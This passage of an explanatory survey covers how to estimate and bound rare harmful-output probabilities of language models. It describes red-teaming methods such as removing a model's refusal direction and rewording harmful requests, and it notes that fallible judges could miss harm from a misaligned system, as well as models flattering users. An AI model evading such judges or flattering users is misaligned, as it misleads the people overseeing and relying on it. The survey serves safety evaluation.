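# Sound probability bounds and point estimates for rare safety failures of generative models

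## What a failure probability is and what it means to bound it

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other data by sampling at random from a probability distribution learned from examples. The best-known kind is the large language model, which powers chatbots and coding assistants. Because each response is a random draw, a model can answer the same question harmlessly a thousand times and then give a harmful answer. How safe a model is in some respect can therefore be measured by its failure probability, p, which is the probability that a response breaks a stated rule, for instance by containing someone's private email address or code with a known security hole.

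For a well-trained model, p is often tiny, but it still matters because deployed models receive so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, yield one harmful response a day on average. A small beta test would almost certainly miss this failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same gap between the few queries a developer can test and the billions a deployed model receives. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as a range of probabilities for which plain sampling is computationally infeasible.

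### From next tokens to a failure probability

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. One run of the model, called a forward pass, takes the prompt and the response so far and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Generation stops when the draw is a special end token or when the response reaches a length cap. So the probability of a response y₁…yₙ to a prompt x is a product:

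P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a coding assistant can generate at most three tokens, and a user asks it for a command that lists the files in a folder. The model assigns a probability of 0.01 to "rm", the Unix command that deletes files, as the first token. After "rm", it assigns 0.1 to "-rf", and after "rm -rf", it assigns 0.3 to "/". The response "rm -rf /", an instruction to delete everything on the machine, then has probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

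An oracle is a fixed test that decides which responses count as failures. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the oracle be deterministic and depend only on the response. Its three oracles are a match against 3,294 leaked email addresses, a rule-based detector of insecure code, and a toxicity classifier for which a score of 0.5 or more counts as a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also requires that once a partial response is a failure, every continuation of it is one too. A string match meets this condition because a forbidden string stays in the text once the model has written it. A test for insecure code may not meet it, since a later line can sometimes repair an earlier one.

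Given an oracle, p for the prompt x is the sum of P(y | x) over every response y that the oracle labels a failure. In the example, suppose the oracle labels a response a failure if it contains "rm -rf /" or "rm -rf ~" (the tilde stands for the user's home folder), and the tilde has probability 0.1 at the position where the slash had 0.3. The second command has probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. If no other response contains either string, p = 0.0003 + 0.0001 = 0.0004.

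That sum was easy because the two failing responses were known in advance. In general, one would have to go through every possible response, and a vocabulary of V tokens and a length of L give V to the power L of them. Wadhwa and colleagues put a modern vocabulary at about 150,000 tokens. The three-token toy example therefore has about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ possible responses, and finding all their probabilities would take about 22.5 billion forward passes, or 260 days at a thousand passes a second. At 16 tokens, the cap in their email test, the count is about 7 × 10⁸². Most of these responses are gibberish with almost no probability, but they cannot be ignored, because their probabilities add up and rare failures are among them.

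### Which prompt arrives, and which response the model draws

So far the prompt has been fixed. In use it varies too, so "a one-in-a-million failure" can mean two different things, depending on whether the chance lies in which prompt arrives or in which output the model samples.

Suppose model A always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt has exactly one response, and one prompt in a million makes it fail. Model B samples its tokens at random and has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ on every prompt. Averaged over prompts and responses, both models have p = 10⁻⁶, or one failure per million requests on average. But a user who has found A's bad prompt can reproduce the failure every time, while ten thousand attempts at any prompt give B only about a 1 percent chance of at least one failure. A's developer can also find the bad prompt and fix it, whereas B's failures aren't tied to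 any particular prompt.

A test that takes one response to each of many prompts cannot distinguish A from B. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a model's score into the variance between questions (data variance) and the variance between repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions (prediction variance). A has no prediction variance and B has no data variance, but their totals are equal, so only repeated draws on the same prompt can distinguish them.

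Published research is divided in the same way. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the situation of model A, using random prompts and small language models whose output has no randomness. Nazeri and colleagues fix one prompt and study the randomness of the response. A probability of 10⁻⁶ from one line of work is therefore not comparable with the same number from the other.

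Real chatbots mix both kinds of chance, and the evidence suggests that neither is negligible. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When the model always took the most probable token, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful response. When it drew tokens at random, 74 percent got at least one harmful response in 10,000 tries. They also had another model reword each request 25 times without adversarial intent. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, their estimate of p rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the worst rewording, a factor of 300 million. The smaller estimate is far too low to check by direct counting, so the exact factor deserves little trust. Even so, p measured on one wording is a poor guide to p on another.

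Describing a whole population of prompts therefore requires choosing a summary of p. The average of p determines how many failures to expect. The share of prompts whose p exceeds some level measures how common individually dangerous prompts are. Angell and colleagues also consider the chance that at least one of n arriving prompts has a p above that level. This chance is 1 − Fⁿ, where F is the share of prompts at or below the level. With a level of 0.5 and a million prompts, it is about 63 percent for model A and zero for model B, even though their average p is the same.

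### Estimates, confidence bounds and deterministic bounds

Go back to the coding assistant and its true p of 0.0004, and suppose that nobody knows this value.

An evaluator draws 3,000 responses to the prompt, sees no failure and reports 0/3,000 = 0. This is a point estimate, a single number offered as the value of p, with no guarantee about whether it is too high or too low. At this p, 30 percent of such test runs contain no failure. Wu and Hilton note more generally that when p is far below one over the number of draws, the observed share of failures is almost always 0, whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

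A statistician can use the same 3,000 draws to compute a 95 percent confidence interval, which here runs from 0 to 0.001. The ends of the interval are called confidence bounds, and the section on test runs explains how the number of draws sets the upper one. The 95 percent describes the procedure. If many evaluators repeated the whole exercise, at least 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain p in the long run. Any particular interval either contains p or does not, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the interval itself.

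Another evaluator searches the possible responses instead of sampling them, starting with the likely ones and adding up their exact probabilities. Suppose the search stops after it has found safe responses with a total probability of 0.8 and one failing response, "rm -rf /", with probability 0.0003. Then p is at least 0.0003, and it is at most 0.2 because safe responses account for 0.8. The remaining 0.1997 is unresolved mass, the probability of responses that the search has not yet classified. The bounds 0.0003 and 0.2 are deterministic, which means they hold with certainty given the model, the oracle and the settings.

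A deterministic bound is sound if it holds with certainty, and a confidence bound is sound if it holds at its stated confidence level. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, rates verification methods on a scale from 0 to 10. It puts sound bounds on the probability of failure at level 9, ad hoc testing at level 1, and automated attempts to provoke failures in between.

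A sound bound can still be vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out, as with "p is at least 0 and at most 1". A useful bound is also tight, meaning close to p, and for rare failures closeness should be measured by ratio. The confidence interval's upper end of 0.001 is 2.5 times the true p. The search's upper end of 0.2 is 500 times the true p, which is loose, but its lower end is three quarters of p, which is quite tight. Differences can make a loose bound look tight. If the true p were 0.000001, a bound of 0.001 would be off by less than 0.001, but at a million requests a day, p would correspond to one failure a day and the bound to a thousand. Wu and Hilton score their estimates by ratio for the same reason.

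Intersecting the two intervals takes the upper bound from sampling and the lower bound from the search, which puts p between 0.0003 and 0.001 at 95 percent confidence. Neither interval is enough alone, because sampling without a failure gives no useful lower bound and the search gives a poor upper bound if it stops early.

In practice, the lower and upper bounds can be far apart. In one experiment by Nazeri and colleagues on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, every method had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Sampling gave an estimate of 0 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.052. A search of the response tree proved that p was at least about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Together, these results show that failure is possible, but the upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

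### Thresholds and verdicts

Whether an interval is tight enough depends on how it will be used. Let the failure threshold, t, be the largest failure probability that a decision-maker will accept. The section on deployment claims discusses where t should come from. Let L be the lower bound and U the upper bound. A prompt or a model is certified safe when U is at most t, certified risky when L is above t, and open when L is at most t but U is above it. The verdicts for the toy case are as follows.

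| Threshold t | Confidence interval, 0 to 0.001 | Deterministic interval, 0.0003 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | open | certified risky |
| 0.0005 | open | open |
| 0.01 | certified safe, at 95% confidence | open |
| 0.25 | certified safe, at 95% confidence | certified safe |

At t = 0.0005 the assistant is acceptable, since p is 0.0004, but neither interval can establish this. An open verdict depends as much on how much work the evaluator has done as on the model. Reading an upper bound of 0.2 as a 20 percent risk is a mistake, and reading a lower bound of 0 as no risk is a worse one.

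Some groups report the probability of a safe response instead of the probability of a failure. If the safe-response probability lies between a and b, the failure probability lies between 1 − b and 1 − a. Wadhwa and colleagues, for example, report average safe-response bounds of 0.684 and 0.908 for the model Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, so the average failure bounds are 0.092 and 0.316. Their safe-response threshold of 0.9 becomes a failure threshold of t = 0.1. The average interval contains this threshold, but most of the intervals for individual prompts do not. Of the 300 prompts, 54 are certified risky, 142 are certified safe, and 104 are undecided.

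Converting bounds on the probability of a safe response into bounds on the probability of failure keeps the interval's width the same but changes the ratio between its endpoints. For rare failures, this change can be large. For example, safe-response bounds of 0.999 and 0.999999 differ by about 0.1%, while the corresponding failure bounds of 0.000001 and 0.001 differ by a factor of 1,000.

### What the number depends on

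Every value of p, and every bound on it, is specific to a particular model, oracle, set of prompts and sampling settings. If any of these changes, the old value or bound no longer applies.

Temperature probably has the largest effect of these settings. Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which sharpens the distribution when T is below 1 and flattens it when T is above 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 1, the rarer one falls to about one in ten billion at temperature 0.2. In the experiment by Nazeri and colleagues, the proven lower bound on p was about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2. Lower bounds alone cannot prove that p fell that far, but a decrease is consistent with the effect of temperature on rare tokens. Two other settings, top-k and top-p,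 keep only the most probable candidate tokens and rescale their probabilities, which makes some failures impossible and others more likely. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore limit their guarantees to the unmodified distribution at temperature 1 and to responses within their length cap.

When failures are very rare, the oracle is the least reliable part of the estimate. Suppose it wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, and the true rate of harmful responses is one in a million. Then p, as the oracle defines it, is about 0.0001, a hundred times too high, and even a correct bound on p mostly reflects the oracle's mistakes. Missed harms are worse than false alarms, because an oracle that never detects some kind of harm will support a sound certificate of safety for a model that does that harm. Angell and colleagues, who use language models as judges, acknowledge that these judges are fallible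 and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that they miss.

These points also apply beyond language models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, as a 100 percent guarantee under specified assumptions, and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. The probability p describes only a system's outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that without a model of the surrounding world, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, not what the outputs lead to. For example, a bound on the probability that the assistant writes "rm -rf /" does not cover the chance that somebody runs the command.

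## Point estimates of rare failures

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability p is to draw n responses, count the k failures and report k/n. This is plain Monte Carlo sampling. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to p over many test runs, but any single run can be far off. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so its relative standard error is about 1/√(np) when p is small. Relative precision therefore depends on np, the expected number of failures. A relative error of about 10 percent requires 100 expected failures, which takes ten million draws at p = 0.00001.

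Suppose an evaluator takes only 1,000 draws at this p. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99 percent, and the estimate is then 0. In the other 1 percent of runs there is almost always exactly one failure, and the estimate is 0.001, which is 100 times too high. A run of this size never gives an estimate near p. The estimates average to p only because the rare overestimates offset the zeros.

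A user can at least tell from the failure count that such a run was too small. Very large runs have the same problem at smaller probabilities. Wu and Hilton ran their models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference values for their experiments, and an event with probability 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in that many inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* gives a relative standard error of about 48 percent for such a reference value.

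### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets more failures out of the same number of draws. The evaluator samples from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change:

1. Choose a proposal Q that gives failing responses more probability than the model's own distribution P does.
2. Draw n responses from Q and label each one with the oracle.
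3. Give each failing response y the weight P(y)/Q(y), and give each safe response the value 0.
4. Average the n values.

The average is an unbiased estimate of p, because

p = Σ P(y) = Σ Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y),

where both sums run over the failing responses, and the second sum is the expected value of step 4. The argument needs Q to give some probability to every failing response that P can produce. If Q gives a failure no probability at all, it can never turn up, and its share of p is missing from the estimate.

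The coding assistant in the previous section generates "rm -rf /" with probability 0.0003 and "rm -rf ~" with probability 0.0001. Both commands begin with "rm", which the model generates with probability 0.01. If an evaluator raises this to 0.5 and leaves the probabilities of everything after "rm" unchanged, failures become 50 times as likely, with a total probability of 0.02, and each failing response has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. About 20 of 1,000 draws are then failures, which gives an estimate of 20 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0004 with a relative standard error of 22 percent. Plain sampling would need about 50,000 draws for the same precision, and with 1,000 draws it would give an estimate of 0 in two runs out of three.

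The ideal proposal produces only failing responses, each in proportion to its probability under P. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives p exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, so practical methods all approximate it.

### Unbiased, and usually too low

A poor approximation can cause errors that are hard to detect. Suppose the evaluator's proposal makes the tilde command very common, with probability 0.2, but makes the slash command rarer than in the real model, with probability 0.0001. The weights are 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 for the tilde and 0.0003/0.0001 = 3 for the slash.

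In 1,000 draws, the tilde command appears about 200 times and contributes 0.0001 to the estimate. The slash command, which accounts for three quarters of p, does not appear in 90 percent of runs. In those runs the estimate is about 0.0001, a quarter of the true value. When the slash command appears once, its weight of 3 adds 0.003, raising the estimate to 0.0031, almost eight times the true value. The average over all runs is still 0.0004 because the estimator is unbiased.

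The evaluator cannot detect this from an ordinary run, which contains 200 failures and gives a standard error of about 6 percent. Evaluators commonly check whether a few large weights dominate the total, but here the large weight belongs to a response that is not in the sample, so the check does not reveal the problem. Repeating the run a few times may not reveal it either, since seven runs have only about an even chance of including the slash command. The error usually makes the model look safer than it is.

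### Steering a model toward harmful responses

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the failure probability of a single prompt. Their proposal distribution is an unsafe version of the model under test, which they build by steering its activations, the numbers a network computes between prompt and output. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and take the difference between the two groups' average activations, which gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction from the activations during generation gives a model that refuses less often but otherwise resembles the original.

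Stronger steering produces harmful responses more often but also moves the proposal further from the original model, which makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original's. They also use the steered model only for the first few tokens of a response and then switch to the original, so that only those first tokens affect the weight. They test combinations of settings on a tenth of the requests, choose the combination whose proposal is closest to the ideal one, and use it for every request.

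Blending ensures that the proposal can produce everything the original can, but the weights can still be large. If the original contributes half of the blend, each token multiplies the weight by at most 2, so the limit over 20 tokens is about a million.

The main experiment used the 313 harmful requests described earlier and five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each request, the researchers compared estimates from up to 1,000 steered draws with the result of 10,000 plain draws. They report that steering gave matching estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and that 500 steered draws are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They also found more requests with a non-zero failure probability using 500 steered draws than using 1,000 plain draws. In a second test, they estimated how often two models flatter the user or invent facts when answering leading but harmless questions.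 Here importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer fault.

The 10,000 plain draws limit how small a probability these checks can test, and the comparison leaves out requests for which those draws contained no failure. A request with p = 3 × 10⁻⁵ would be left out 74 percent of the time. Otherwise, its reference value would be at least 10⁻⁴, more than three times too high. So the experiment is good evidence for probabilities of 10⁻³ and above, weak evidence around 10⁻⁴, and no evidence for much smaller estimates. A direct test gave stronger support to the high estimates for reworded requests. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response within 100 plain draws to 11 percent of the original wordings and to 61 percent of the wordings with the highest estimates.

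The method's most likely serious error is the one in the toy example. If a model can fail in a way that its steered version seldom reproduces, the estimate will usually be too low and the run will look normal. A second proposal built differently, such as by fine-tuning or with a special prompt, could expose the problem if the two estimates disagree, but agreement would not rule it out. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a paid interface.

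### Failures over random prompts

Wu and Hilton first applied such methods to language models and named the problem low probability estimation. Other researchers had studied it earlier for image classifiers. Wu and Hilton fed random strings to three small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with one, two and four layers. The strings came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, English words or fragments of Python code. For each distribution, they estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular target token. The targets had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to tell these probabilities apart.

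They tested two families of methods. One is importance sampling over prompts, in two versions:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) treats each position in the prompt separately and favours tokens that tend to raise the target's score.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through complete prompts and favours those with a high target score, so it can also pick up combinations of tokens that matter only together.

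Both versions have to find actual prompts that trigger the target. When they find none, they return 0.

The other family, activation extrapolation, works without any triggering prompts. Its simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's score falls below the highest score, fits a bell curve to these gaps and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes. The more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on 65,536 random prompts and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, making about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target.

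QLD works well when a failure needs both parts to be unusual at once. Sampling then only has to find each unusual part separately, and in the best case the number of samples needed falls from about 1/p to about 1/√p, or from 100 million to 10,000 for p = 10⁻⁸. But QLD recombines the two parts as if they were independent, and in a real network they are only uncorrelated. It will underestimate p if the parts tend to be extreme together, and overestimate p if extreme values of one tend to exclude extreme values of the other. More samples don't remove this error. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD a much larger budget, its score improved for a while and then levelled off, still worse than importance sampling's.

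Wu and Hilton scored the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, so false reassurance is penalized more than false alarm. On the four-layer model, the average losses were 1.48 for MHIS, 1.92 for ITGIS, 2.16 for QLD and 2.48 for GLD. Using the best constant guess for every target, which stands in for plain sampling, gave an average loss of 2.62. Even MHIS was not precise, since a single estimate with a loss of 1.48 is either 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. MHIS was also the best method on the two-layer model, but ITGIS beat it on the one-layer model. Wu and Hilton think that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores.

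Importance sampling performed best in this comparison, but Wu and Hilton give an example where it must do worse. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash. The probability of a given hash is still easy to estimate, because a good hash function behaves like a random one. A method that can only count failures it has found would estimate that probability as 0.

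### Multilevel splitting and a reversed ranking

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is 0, and the importance-sampling methods often return 0. Wu and Hilton avoided this by passing every method's output x through a curve ax^c + b, whose constants they fitted using the true probabilities. A developer with a new model doesn't have the true probabilities, so they have only the raw output.

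*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the benchmark with a loss that needs no such repair. For an estimate e of a true probability p, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + s)^α dt, with t running from p to e.

The small constant s keeps the loss finite when e is 0. The exponent α sets the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss is about the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily. With α = 2 and s = 0 the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

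The paper also adds a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, an older technique that breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Instead of waiting for a one-in-a-billion event, the evaluator looks for cases that go some of the way toward it, concentrates on those, and looks for cases that go further. The new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), does this with activations:

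1. Take 2,000 activations from random prompts, and score each by how close the target token comes to being the model's top choice.
2. Set a level that about 40 percent of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy about at random for 900 small steps, rejecting every step that would take it below the level.
5. Repeat with a higher level until the target is the top choice, and multiply the survival rates together.

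If 40 percent of activations survive each level, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels, because 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Hundreds of activations survive each level, so the estimator seldom has none left to count.

On the four-layer model the average losses were as follows. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Loss in Wu and Hilton, after fitting | New loss, equal penalties (α = 1.5) | New loss, underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
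|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | not included | 28 | 4,547 |

The importance-sampling methods fall from first place to last, partly because the new loss fully penalizes their estimates of zero, which the fitted curve had replaced with sensible small numbers. The size of this penalty depends on s, so the huge values in the last column mean little on their own. Fixing a bug in the original QLD code also contributed to the change in ranking by improving QLD's results.

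GA-AMLS does better than QLD when underestimates and overestimates are penalized equally, but QLD does better when underestimates are penalized more heavily. QLD's estimates are mostly too high, especially for the rarest targets, while GA-AMLS is closer to the truth overall but sometimes far too low. The better method therefore depends on how harmful a false reassurance is compared with a false alarm. The lead of GA-AMLS under equal penalties is also less secure than it looks in the table. The two methods are nearly tied on the two-layer model, at 51 and 54, and GA-AMLS no longer wins on every model once the targets with the noisiest reference values are removed. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

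When importance sampling returns zero, users know that the search failed. The errors of QLD and GA-AMLS are much harder to notice, because both methods return plausible numbers that barely change from run to run. The paper ran each method five times on 264 targets. Within each group of targets, the typical spread between runs of the same method was at most about 0.1 powers of ten, while the errors varied from target to target by 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten. Getting the same answer from five runs is therefore almost no evidence that the answer is right.

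The trouble with GA-AMLS seems to come mainly from step 4, where the random moves follow a smooth distribution fitted to real activations. The estimate is the target's probability under this fitted distribution, which for very rare events depends on how thick the distribution's tails are. In a test on 12 targets with hexadecimal prompts, the paper's default distribution gave one estimate that was at least a thousand times too low. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, 11 of the 12 estimates were that far off. A user who doesn't know the true probabilities has little basis for choosing between the two. The activations the method reaches may also not correspond to any possible prompt.

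All of this evidence comes from tiny models, prompts of unrelated random tokens, and failures that consist of a single token, which a developer could filter out. The paper presents its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) applies a similar idea to the text of a response. The method samples only from the original model, but at intervals it shifts the sampling budget toward partial responses that look more likely to end in failure. It doesn't require building a proposal or fitting a distribution of activations. Liu and colleagues report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. The method still depends on identifying which partial responses are likely to fail. Responses that look harmless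 at first but end in failure could get too little of the budget, and the estimate would again tend to be too low.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer who has estimated p for a thousand test prompts may want to forecast p for the worst prompt among the next hundred thousand. Jones and colleagues do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest values of a transformed version of p follow the Gumbel pattern.

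For each test prompt, the researchers compute the score ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds. Under the Gumbel assumption, the score of Q(n) is linear in log n for large n. They fit this linear relationship to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p of about 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of about 10⁻⁶. The factor is then three quarters, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻³·⁴, or about 1 in 2,400, for the worst in 100,000. This last forecast is far higher than the p of any test prompt.

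The main test covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each one. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000, for two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

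The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. A developer can test the method on a small scale by fitting the line to 100 prompts and predicting the worst of 900 others. But the test data don't show whether the line stays straight further out. The line is also based on ten points, so a different random set of prompts can move it considerably.

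Two assumptions matter more than the curve. The test prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, so the method does not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The method also needs a non-zero p for the prompts at the top of the range, where plain sampling often gives zero. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore used substitutes that can be computed in a single forward pass. One is the probability of a particular harmful sentence, which is lower than the probability of giving harmful help in any wording. Another is the probability of a key word after the model has begun the harmful sentence, which overstates the risk unless an attacker can write the beginning of the response.

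Angell and colleagues suggest replacing these substitutes with their importance-sampling estimates. They estimated p for 7,725 reworded requests and used 30 percent of them to predict how likely the remaining 70 percent were to include a prompt above a given level of p. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy because the rewordings came from only 309 requests and the researchers split them at random, so versions of the same request presumably ended up on both sides. They also read the distribution directly from the data instead of fitting a Gumbel tail, so their method cannot usefully predict the chance of a prompt with p above the highest value in the test set.

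### Where a point estimate is enough

When comparing two models, it matters little whether an estimate is above or below the truth. If their failure probabilities on a prompt are 0.001 and 0.002, then 27,000 plain draws from each should give about 27 and 54 failures, a difference three times its standard error. The ranking can depend on the number of draws. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request had few draws, but to more requests after 1,000 draws each. Estimates with a hidden bias are riskier here, because the bias may differ between the models. If steering works well on one model and badly on the other, the second will look safer than it is.

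Importance sampling is also a good way to find failures, which are useful even if the estimate is wrong. Each is an actual prompt or response that a developer can read and fix, and for a response, the model's own probabilities give the exact chance of producing it. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling over prompts amounts to red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and that training a model on the results is adversarial training. QLD and GA-AMLS produce no examples of failures. Wu and Hilton are interested in activation extrapolation because a developer could train a model to lower the estimate directly, even when nobody can find a prompt that triggers the failure.

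The third use is planning tests. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to divide a computing budget between several models that write attack prompts. An estimate of p also suggests how long a test should be, since about 3/p draws give a 95 percent chance of at least one failure, or about 30,000 draws for an estimate of 10⁻⁴. If the true value is 10⁻³, failures will appear early and the evaluator can stop. If it is 10⁻⁵, the run will probably end without a failure. The evaluator will then have lost some computing time but will not have approved an unsafe model because of the estimate.

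## Upper bounds from test runs

If an evaluator runs n trials without a failure, the point estimate of p is 0. The run also rules out large values of p, because a model that failed often would probably have failed at least once. The upper bound on p depends on n and on how much risk of error the evaluator accepts.

Write α for that risk, so that α = 0.05 means 95 percent confidence. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound U is the value of p at which this probability equals α:

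(1 − U)ⁿ = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n).

The bound is wrong only if p is above U. In that case a clean run has a probability below α, so the evaluator will rarely report a wrong bound. For the 3,000 clean draws from the coding assistant, U is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.000998, rounded to 0.001 in the first section.

For large n, U is very close to −ln α/n. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, p is at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence after n clean trials, which is known as the "rule of three". At 99.9 percent confidence the 3 becomes 6.9, so cutting the risk of a wrong bound from 5 percent to 0.1 percent takes only 2.3 times as many trials. Lowering the threshold tenfold at the same confidence always takes ten times as many.

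A model needs to be much better than the threshold to pass such a test reliably. With 3/t trials, a model whose p is a third of t passes without a failure only 37 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, it needs a p of about t/60.

### When some trials fail

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. Suppose the evaluator sees k failures in n trials. The upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability α/2, and the lower bound is the value at which k or more would have probability α/2:

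Σ C(n, j) Uʲ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α/2, with j running from 0 to k

Σ C(n, j) Lʲ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α/2, with j running from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. When k is 0, L is 0. The risk α is split in two because the interval can miss p on either side. An evaluator who wants only an upper bound can assign all of α to that side. When k is 0, this gives the rule of three, an upper bound of about 3/n instead of the two-sided interval's 3.7/n.

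If the coding assistant fails 4 times in 10,000 draws, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.00011 to 0.00102. The point estimate of 0.0004 matches the true rate exactly, but the ends of the interval differ by a factor of nine. A one-sided upper bound also rises with the number of failures, from about 4.7/n after one to 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. During a test, the bound falls slowly while no failures occur and jumps at each failure. Nazeri and colleagues show these jumps for a prompt that produced four harmful responses at temperature 1 and none at temperature 0.7.

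Their experiments also show that a small number of tokens gives only weak evidence of safety. With 1,000 generated tokens per test and no failures, the upper bounds ranged from 0.038 to 0.284. The formula implies that the test with the lowest bound had about 95 complete responses and the test with the highest had about 11. The bounds differ because of the length of the responses, not their safety.

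### What 95 percent confidence means

The procedure gives a U at or above p at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the true value of p. This does not mean that p has a 95 percent chance of being below one particular U. That chance can be far from 95 percent when most of the models under test are bad.

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 trials on each of 1,000 models, of which 990 have p = 0.0011 and 10 have p = 0.00001, and certifies those with no failures as having p of at most 0.001. Each model with p = 0.0011 has a 3.7 percent chance of passing, so about 36 of them are wrongly certified, along with nearly all of the 10 good models. Almost four in five certificates are therefore wrong. The procedure still meets its guarantee, because it gave a wrong bound for only about 36 of the 1,000 models. The guarantee limits the share of wrong bounds among all models tested, not among the certified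 models that a buyer sees.

### A tight and a loose bound on the same data

Two bounds can both be sound and still differ enormously. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard tool for averages of independent results that lie between 0 and 1. It gives the upper bound

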